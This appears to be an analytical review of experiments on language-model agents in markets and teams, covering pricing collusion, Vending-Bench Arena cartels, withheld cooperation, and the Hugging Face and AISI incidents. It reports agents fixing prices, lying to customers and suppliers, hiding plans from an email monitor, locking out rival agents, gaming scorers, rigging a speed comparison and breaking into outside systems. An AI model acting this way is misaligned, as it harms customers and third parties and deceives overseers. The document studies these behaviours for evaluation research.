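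After the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices when they compete hard, so matching alone cannot establish it. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the common price was above cost, and the post does not include that figure. The explicit price floors are much stronger evidence because the agents wrote down their agreement.

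Theory suggests that a high price should be harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows. Consider again the sellers who can charge 3 or 2.6, with a unit cost of 1 and ten customers per round. If n sellers share the customers, each earns 20/n at the high price and 16/n at the low one, while a seller who undercuts all the others earns 16 once. When p is the chance of another round, holding the price pays if

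p ≥ (16 − 20/n)/(16 − 16/n).

The threshold is 0.75 for two sellers, 0.875 for three and about 0.94 for five. Each additional seller makes undercutting more attractive, because the seller who undercuts takes customers from more rivals.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this and several other differences between sellers using versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. The agents could not send messages. The prompt made an agent patient or impatient by setting the period over which it should maximize profit. In some pairings, one seller also had less access to its rival's past prices, which makes it harder to notice and therefore punish a price cut.

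| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program | 2% or 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

In the Q-learning pairing, prices were 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it if the program was still learning. Pairing models of different sizes did little to lower prices, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

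The result for three sellers suggests that a new competitor does not always help customers. Part of the increase may come from the comparison with the competitive price, which usually falls when another seller enters. The drop from three sellers to five is still large. Keppo and colleagues also report that their main findings held for GPT-5-mini, and that this model responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

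These results don't contradict Anthropic's findings for larger groups, because the sellers in that game could use a private channel to settle on a price floor instead of inferring one from past prices. But they make it risky to generalize from two copies of the same model with the same prompt, which is the easiest case to set up and among the most likely to produce high prices.

### The same goal with a different view of the market

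Prices can also depend on how the software presents the market to the agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using a model in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. In one version, the agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a price in every period. In the other, it saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, gave a set of probabilities from which the software drew the agent's prices.

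When agents of the first type met, prices stayed high and customers kept only 15 per cent of the available gains from trade. With the second type, prices fell close to the competitive level and customers kept 95 per cent. Bichler and colleagues ran the first type five times for 300 periods and the second ten times for 2,000 periods. The second type's runs were longer, but prices in them fell quickly.

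Changing one feature at a time showed which ones lowered prices. In a market like Fish's, giving probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's prices or summarizing the history roughly halved the price index, and the full second version brought it down to 0.13. With full histories and visible rival prices, at least 96 per cent of the agents' notes discussed the opponent, in terms such as anchoring a price or avoiding a price war, compared with no more than 6 per cent when histories were summarized and rival prices hidden. Each variant had only five runs, which differed widely, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

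This complicates the case for varying incentives. Every agent was supposed to earn money for its own firm, yet the outcome moved most of the way from monopoly to competition when the information changed. A test that varied only the reward rule would not have shown this effect.

The study also includes cases in which competing was profitable. High prices raise an agent's profit only if its rivals do not undercut them. Against four conventional learning programs, the agent with summaries took 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting programs that were slow to learn. The agent with full histories did worse against one program that learned faster, which priced just below the agent's high price and took 71 per cent of the combined profit.

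In a mixed market run on Gemini 3 Flash, one agent charged the highest permitted price, 0.36, in each of the last 100 periods. The other matched that price in two thirds of those periods and undercut it by the smallest possible step in the rest, which gave it 66 per cent of the profit. Customers paid almost the monopoly price, but the first agent never retaliated. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for such results and say that a seller may still be able to profit by cutting a stable high price. They ran this market only once, as they did their markets with more sellers. A market with three full-history agents ended at an average price of 0.26, and one with four ended at the ceiling. The price was therefore higher with four sellers than with three, the reverse of what Keppo and colleagues found.

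### Vending-Bench with and without rivals

In pricing games, an agent does little except choose a price. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, is closer to running a business. One agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating, restocking, setting prices and handling complaints. The agent's score is its final bank balance, and its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email and trade with one another.

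In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on Vending-Bench 2 with an average balance of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus achieved this partly by lying to a customer about a refund and deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. In the Arena, it organized a cartel with prices of $2.50 and $3.00, according to the website Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' post. When its rivals went along, it noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) quotes this remark as evidence that collusion can arise without anyone designing it.

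The cartel cannot have contributed to the record, because Vending-Bench 2 has no rival agents to collude with. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes Claude Opus 5's later record of $11,182 to competitive operation, but TechFeed, a Japanese site, lists it as a solo score and gives separate balances for the Arena.

Vending-Bench 2 shows how a model treats customers and suppliers, but it has no rivals with whom the model could form a cartel. The Arena adds rivals, email and trade at the same time, so comparing the two tests does not show how competition affects a model's honesty. A model might fix prices in the Arena because it is competing for customers, because it can email its rivals, or because it can trade stock for a promise. Andon Labs could separate these causes by running the Arena with the same rivals but no email, and again with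 email but no trade.

### Cartels and balances

In Andon Labs' results, the most collusive models did not finish with the most money, which suggests that the Arena's score does not simply reward collusion.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | Conduct towards rivals | Place in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
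| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Below Opus 4.7 | Started every cartel in five runs | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,181.87, a record | Broke 11 agreements | About $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no trace in Opus 4.8 of the deception and power-seeking that the company had seen in earlier Claude models. Price-fixing was less frequent but still occurred. In one case, Opus 4.8 agreed to a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also openly threatened a rival that had cut prices, warning that a price war would ruin the rival first. Fish and colleagues could only infer threats of this kind from their agents' notes.

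Opus 4.8 usually seemed to turn down deals because of the risk of a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. The Arena has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and in one run Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it, decided that the rules did not forbid price coordination, and went ahead. This suggests some of its restraint might disappear in a market where it expected no enforcement.

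Opus 4.8 colluded less and ended with lower balances, but the logs contain more ordinary explanations than honesty for its lower ranking. It wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, paid suppliers roughly twice as much, and often left its machine nearly empty. It also priced its Coke well above its competitors' and kept the price there after sales had stopped, justifying it as premium positioning.

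Fable 5 returned to some of the earlier behavior. In the five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both, so either its cartels earned too little or other mistakes cost it more than they earned.

Five runs are too few to establish much about a tendency, so the company ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two models with the same tendency would differ by at least this much about one time in ten, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. But the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus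 4.8's, so email volume does not explain everything.

In one of the runs in which Fable 5 planned a cartel, it had earlier called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". That makes it harder to defend the model on the grounds that it was told to do whatever it takes in a game where nobody gets hurt, and that fixing prices there is no worse than bluffing at cards. It did, however, sometimes reason that the customers were only part of a simulation. In another case described by the site NeuronFeed, it refused a rival's invitation by email while privately planning to match the rival's prices, so a monitor that read only the emails would have recorded a refusal.

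### Agreements that broke at once

Some agreements in the Arena hardly lasted long enough to harm customers. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and as soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64, but if customers always choose the cheapest machine, Sol could expect to sell three times as many bottles as it would have at the agreed price.

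Sol's offer looks like a cartel proposal in the chat log, but it worked as a trick on the other sellers. Scoring agents on profit rewards such deception as well as collusion. Sol finished with the highest balance, although no one has shown how much of it came from this episode.

TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. A model that makes more agreements has more to break, so these counts don't show which model breaks them at the highest rate. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing about it for a week, and both rivals undercut K3 during that time. K3 ended with about $3,200.

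Two features of the Arena would lead an agent that reasons well to break its promises. First, the year has a known last day. Second, the Arena is a contest, even though the instructions mention only the balance, so an agent that cares about finishing first is playing for profit relative to its rivals. Repeating the Arena with an uncertain end date and no published ranking would show whether either feature matters.

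### High prices from poor play

Opus 4.8's pricing of Coke shows that an agent can overcharge without help from its rivals. Bad pricing, a habit shared by two copies of a model, and a threat of punishment can all produce the same average price, so telling them apart requires further experiments.

Keppo and colleagues ran the most useful checks for poor play. Before pairing their agents, they confirmed that the model could find both a monopolist's best price and the competitive price in a single encounter, each to within 5 per cent. Two impatient agents then priced competitively, but two patient ones did not. A model that was simply bad at pricing would have overcharged in both cases. Fish and colleagues ran a weaker check by choosing GPT-4 for its performance as a monopolist, which shows that it could find a profitable price but not that it could price competitively.

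Shared habits are harder to rule out. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran with communication, all the agents adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which lowered their rewards. Identical models can evidently act alike without benefiting. Pairing a model with a different kind of agent removes this possibility, and when Keppo and colleagues paired one with a Q-learning program, prices fell almost to the competitive level. That result fits a shared habit, but it also fits a failed attempt at collusion, because the Q-learning program may have been unable to follow any arrangement the model was trying to establish.

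Forcing an agent to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did, would show whether rivals punish undercutting. Bichler and colleagues name such tests as the next step in studying the high prices they found. In the Arena, agents sometimes make similar cuts unprompted when they break an agreement. Andon Labs could learn a good deal from its existing logs by recording what the betrayed rivals charged afterwards.

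## Withheld help and unplanned teamwork in tests scored on success

The sellers in Vending-Bench Arena had an obvious reason to break their promises, because their interests conflicted. Members of a team have less reason to let each other down, because their user gives them a common goal. A count of the team's successes shows how much they got done, but not whether they helped each other. Testers can also mistakenly treat agents as separate when they are working together.

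### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a test in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents running on the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and then gets a new one. Messages are free and unlimited, a public directory lists who holds what, and agents keep a copy of any piece they send. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximize the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

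Each agent has instructions to maximize total revenue, W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀, where Rᵢ is agent i's own revenue. Sending a piece to a colleague can raise W but does not change the sender's Rᵢ. An agent that follows its instructions will therefore always send the piece, while a purely selfish agent has no reason to send or withhold it. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap.

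The best policy is simply to ask the holders for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Pieces requested in one round arrive in time for the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, which makes 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks for the group. A script that followed this policy completed 204 on average, because tasks become slightly easier as the pieces spread.

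Yadav and colleagues then tried to separate unwillingness from inability by automating one side of the communication. In one condition, software sent all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In another, the agents wrote their own requests and software answered every one truthfully. A third condition added a bonus of $1,000 for each piece an agent sent, and a fourth added a three-line protocol that stated the best policy. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the script's 204.

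| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Sharing bonus | Explicit protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 33 | 37 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 | 31 |
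| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

When software answered the requests, o3 reached 95 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini only 14, although both look incompetent when judged by the normal condition alone. So o3 could do its own part of the job but lacked help from other copies of itself.

For o3, the agents' private notes support this interpretation. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first, and found them in 39 per cent of o3's notes. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", and another planned to wait for replies before sending anything. An agent might reasonably bargain like this if it expects its colleagues to help only those who help them. Sending information is neutral for the sender only if it doesn't affect how others act later. But if all ten agents wait for the others to go first,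 very little work gets done.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is much weaker, although Yadav and colleagues also count it among the models that fail to cooperate. In the normal condition, its agents answered 95 per cent of requests truthfully. Automating the requests should have made their work easier, but output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the maximum. The agents answered fewer requests and submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95 per cent. Leaving a finished task unsubmitted is not a way of withholding help, and only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained the phrases that were common in o3's. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini, in which case this condition does not isolate willingness as cleanly as intended.

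The bonus makes this an incentive-varied evaluation. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. It barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's output, although that model's agents sent even more pieces that nobody had requested. Yadav and colleagues conclude that small bonuses help models that are unwilling and explicit protocols help models that are unable. Only o3 fits this pattern well. GPT-5-mini, which they class as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol also tells agents to send what others request, so it may change what they are willing to do as well as explain how to do it.

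The evidence that more capable models cooperate less, as the title suggests, comes mainly from the contrast between o3 and o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between a general capability rating and the number of tasks completed was 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation in either direction, and all of them date from 2025. The study's method is its more lasting contribution, because a tester who automates each side in turn can learn why a team scored badly.

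### A high merge rate with little collaboration

A team can also score well with hardly any cooperation. In one of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect when somebody merges it.

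The share of pull requests that get merged is an obvious measure of teamwork, because conflicting changes are hard to merge. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and left most of them unmerged. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs.

Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote 100 lines of a 400-line file and others wrote the rest, its code sharing for that file is 75 per cent. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent had very low code sharing and avoided conflicts by keeping to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

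Keeping to separate files is not necessarily a fault, since human programmers also divide up projects to avoid interfering with each other's work. It is hard to tell whether it harmed these projects, because every group, including Sonnet 5's, produced a bad game. The games ran at the wrong speed for people and had interfaces that nobody could understand. The experiment therefore shows that merge rate is a poor measure of collaboration, but not that more collaboration would have produced a better game. Assigning the agents roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

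Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how a count of successes can make teamwork look better than it was. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working independently found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the independent agents weren't told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text. The forum did change what the agents looked for, since they specialized and built their own tools, and the two methods had only 12 flaws in common.

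### Groups that overlook what one member knows

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study how groups share information. Suppose four people have to choose between two job candidates. All four know several facts in favour of the first candidate. Each also knows a fact that the others don't, and together these private facts show that the second candidate is better. The group will choose correctly only if its members share their private facts and take each other's seriously.

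Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 such decisions per model about hiring, investment or buying property. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. When the facts were split among a group, the majority chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time for Mythos 5 and only 17 to 36 per cent of the time for the other models. The other models' groups did worse than a coin toss because the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong answer.

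A tester who gave one agent the full file would therefore learn that the model can weigh the evidence, but might wrongly expect four copies, each with a quarter of the private evidence, to do as well. The group score does not show what went wrong. Agents may keep their private facts to themselves, or they may share them while the others stick to the apparent consensus. Automating one side would help here too. If software posted every private fact to the group and accuracy stayed low, the problem would lie in how agents treat evidence that goes against the majority.

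Making agents more trusting would not solve this. In a related experiment, a model had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied most often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. An agent has to be willing to believe a lone colleague who has important information, but also to doubt one who is making things up.

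### Three agents with incompatible goals

The agents had the same goal in both the information-sharing task and the hidden profiles. Anthropic also tested agents whose users had unknowingly given them conflicting instructions. A program ran on a shared server, and three copies of a model each had to rewrite it in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

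All the models quickly came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own work. The runs ended in one of four ways:

- one agent shut the others out by force;
- all but one gave up;
- all three agreed on a truce;
- the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them an agent first locked the others out and then undid the lockout. In many of the successful truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

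A score for completing the assigned task would rank these endings in almost the reverse order. It would give full credit to an agent that locks out its rivals and finishes the rewrite, since that agent did everything its user asked, and no credit to agents that stop and ask for a decision. The score would be particularly misleading for anyone choosing a model for a server that several people use.

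Agents can keep competing after they agree to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but were likely to favour Rust. It won, and by accepting the result, the other agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking them. Whether that is good cooperation depends on whether the users would have accepted such a contest.

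Anthropic ran this experiment with different models, but the three agents always had conflicting target languages. Without runs in which all three had the same target language, it is unclear how much of the sabotage came from incompatible goals and how much came from the agents finding an unknown program interfering with their work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some AI agents worked together during a test in which OpenAI intended each to work alone. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in parallel to test several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to obtain a secret code. Some of the agents found a way to leave each other messages, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

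METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

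Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw is unusable in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI's scorer checked only the secret code, so models may have passed some of the other impossible tasks by an unintended route.

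The agents' beliefs about the scoring affected their behavior more than the scoring itself did. Within hours, they found a way to work out the correct codes without solving the tasks. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each code. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and the attack did not raise their score.

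The two reports differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says that attempts to look up solutions online were one of the main drivers. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. METR's reading fits the attack itself better, since many of these agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's account covers a longer period, from May to 19 July, and OpenAI also reports that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the correct code. The motives may therefore have differed between agents or changed over time.

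Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. These experiments are weak evidence that agents would give up a real reward for the group. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little computing budget left, and told some that they had no score to lose because they had already seen a code they were not supposed to know.

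It is also unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and METR estimates that more than 90 per cent of them joined in. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who found it may have needed little persuasion. He also wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the group, but OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes some agents acting to stop the transfer of private data. It also describes a few that declined to take part because they considered the activity unethical.

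OpenAI believes the habit of contacting other agents came from training in which agents worked in teams, but METR did not investigate this. METR's researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says the report notes any omission that matters to its conclusions.

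### The AISI runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

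AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could communicate without breaking out of anything. One agent left public offers to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and material that later agents found and used. The exercise rewarded solving the challenge, and AISI believes the agents were still trying to do so. Errors in some prompts had led them to think no permitted solution existed. That does not fully explain why agents broke the rules, since they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

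### When runs are not independent

Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind. The nine runs were therefore not all independent, and they contain less information than nine runs in which each agent started from nothing. Reporting 21 per cent as the rate at which the model behaves this way, with a margin of error for 43 independent runs, would be misleading.

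Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. Suppose each run's result has variance σ², and the results of any two runs have correlation r. The variance of the average over n runs is then

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r).

With independent runs, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Dividing n by the extra factor gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

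For 100 runs with a correlation r of 0.1, the effective sample size is 100/10.9, or about 9. If half of the runs succeed, the standard error of the success rate is about 16.5 percentage points, instead of 5 for independent runs. Adding more runs barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

The formula assumes that every pair of runs is equally correlated, which is rarely true. If the 100 runs form ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups, the effective size is 100/1.9, or about 53. In AISI's exercise, agents could influence only those that ran after them. The formula is therefore better suited to showing how much a small correlation can reduce the effective size than to correcting a published score.

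A larger margin of error also does not correct a score that is wrong on average. Suppose an agent working alone has a 2 per cent chance of solving a hard task, and a tester runs 100 agents. If the agents can share answers on the board and all read it before finishing, one success lets them all pass. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so the tester will most likely report a score of 100 per cent for a model that almost always fails alone. All the runs have the same result, so r is 1 and the effective sample size is one.

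Copies of a model can also act alike without any contact. When 30 agents in an early version of Anthropic's game experiment started work at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Such habits don't make a test of that model on that prompt less precise, since each isolated run is still a fresh sample of its behaviour, but they matter when someone uses the result to predict what many copies will do together. A failure rate of 10 per cent could mean that ten agents in every hundred fail each day, or that all hundred fail on one day in ten. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a job queue all began checking it many times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted.

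A tester who suspects contact between agents can run them in several batches, fully isolated from one another, and treat each batch's average score as one observation. A hundred agents in ten batches then count as ten results, however much the agents within a batch influence one another. Comparing these averages with the scores of agents each run in isolation would also show how much of the success came from working together.

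## Tests that keep the task and change the payoffs

When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus for sharing information, o3's output nearly tripled. The tasks, tools and model stayed the same, so the increase must have come from the bonus or chance. A test of this kind has five steps.

1. Fix the task, the tools, the models and every part of the prompt except the sentence that states the reward.
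2. Choose at least two reward rules that should lead a well-reasoning agent to act differently, and write down the expected difference.
3. Run matched groups, so that each starting position occurs under every rule.
4. Record what the agents do, such as whom they help and what they promise, along with the task score.
5. Compare the rules within each matched set, and report every model separately.

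The second step is easy to get wrong. In the two-seller game, for example, comparing own profit with relative profit in a single round would reveal nothing.

Matching runs by starting position reduces the number needed, because some positions are harder than others. If scores have variance σ² under each rule, and the scores of two runs from the same starting position have correlation r, the variance of the difference between them is 2σ²(1 − r). With r = 0.6, one matched pair estimates the difference as precisely as 2.5 unmatched pairs. Correlation between runs made the AISI results less informative, but it helps here because subtracting one score from the other cancels out what the two runs have in common.

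### Four reward rules for the same job

Suppose agents A and B are writing separate parts of a program, and an evaluator scores each part in points. A has one hour left. It can add 4 points to its own part, help B add 6 points to B's part, or tie up the shared test server, which lowers B's score by 5 points. The table shows how much each choice adds to A's reward under four rules. In the last column, the agent with more points wins a prize of 10, and A is currently 4.5 points behind.

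| A's last hour | Own points | Both agents' points | Own points minus B's | Prize for the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve its own part | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Help B | 0 | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Obstruct B | 0 | −5 | +5 | +10 |

An agent scored only on its own points works on its own part of the task and has no reason to help or harm the other agent. This scoring rule rewards effort, but it also rewards collusion when the agents can gain by taking from outsiders, as two sellers do when they both charge buyers more.

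Sharing the reward makes helping B the best choice as long as A loses nothing by spending the hour. Suppose instead that the hour uses up computing budget worth 3.5 points to A, and that each agent receives half of the total. Helping B then brings A only 3 points, so A does better by free-riding, which here means doing nothing even though its help would gain the team 6 points. Under the first rule, A would still have worked, because it would have received all 4 points for its own part. Language models lose nothing by working unless the test makes them, so a tester who wants to detect free-riding has to make effort reduce the agent's payoff.

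When agent A's reward is its lead over agent B, their rewards are opposed and sabotage earns the most. No deal can benefit both agents, but with three or more agents, two can still gain by working together against a third.

A reward based on rank encourages different behavior depending on the gap in points between agents. An agent 4.5 points behind can win the prize only by obstruction, while one 3 points behind could win it with honest work. An agent 20 points ahead gains nothing from any of the three choices. Agents that meet in many contests can also collude by taking turns losing.

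### Pong with one number changed

Researchers used this design on simpler learning programs long before language-model agents existed. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two programs to play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to stop a ball from getting past. The programs were deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn from experience how much reward to expect from each action. They saw the same screen and could take the same four actions in every condition.

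A player that missed the ball always lost 1 point. Only ρ, the reward for getting the ball past the opponent, varied. At ρ = 1 this is ordinary Pong, and the rewards are opposed. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so they share an interest in keeping it in play.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 148 |
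| 0 | 4.31 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 393 |

With a fully shared penalty (ρ = −1), both programs sometimes moved to the edge of the field and passed the ball straight back and forth indefinitely. Only some rallies reached this state, which is why the standard deviation is as high as 543 hits.

The change was abrupt. The difference between ρ = 1 and ρ = −0.5 shows up in the serving times. Rally lengths were similar, at 7.15 and 6.20 hits, so a tester who looked only at those might have decided that the reward hardly mattered. Once scoring no longer earned a reward, the programs stopped restarting the game, because they could only lose points by playing. The ball was then served only by accident, when one of the random moves built into the software happened to do it after about 400 frames. Refusing to play also avoids losing the ball, but a designer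 hoping for long rallies probably didn't intend it.

Each average comes from ten games the programs played after training. A second pair of programs, trained from scratch, might have switched to long rallies at a different value of ρ. The reward was also a training reward, not a payoff described in a prompt.

### Changing who bears the loss

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) applied the fixed-task design to language models by changing one clause of the prompt. Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and decide in each round how much to give towards a common target. The group succeeds if the contributions reach the target. Otherwise, a rule determines which agents the game eliminates. Chen described the failure that each rule should encourage, then measured the average share of agents eliminated.

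| Whom the rule eliminates | Predicted behaviour | Agents lost, lowest to highest of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round, then everyone | Free-riding | 0 to 41% |
| One agent at random | Keeping resources and trusting to luck | 9 to 40% |
| The agent with the most votes | Forming coalitions instead of contributing | 8 to 76% |
| The poorest agent | Sacrificing the poorest | 15 to 71% |
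| The richest agent | Avoiding the top rank | 9 to 58% |

The experiment covered 228 combinations of resources and targets and 33,924 games. Changing only the rule moved the average loss by at least 22 percentage points for every model. Five of the seven models lost almost no agents when groups faced no penalty until the end, although free-riding was predicted to ruin groups under that rule.

The prediction about the poorest agent has better support. When the three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the two richer agents could reach the target without the poorest. If they give nothing, the game eliminates the poorest agent and the other two survive the round. One model wrote, "by contributing 0 this round, I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant".

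This rule removed the poorest agent in 30 to 87 per cent of games, depending on the model. These figures overstate how often the other agents tried to get it removed, because the rule applies after any failed round, including one that failed because of an arithmetic mistake.

Chen also ran the game without telling GPT-5.1 who would bear the loss. In a one-shot version, the poorest agent's elimination rate was 22 per cent when the prompt did not name the loser and 81 per cent when it did. Chen attributes the difference to the naming, since the payoffs were identical. But an agent that doesn't know whom the rule will eliminate cannot work out what it stands to lose, so the two prompts also gave the agents different information about the payoffs. In repeated games, the agents inferred the hidden rule from the eliminations they saw, and the targeting returned.

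### Motives written into the prompt

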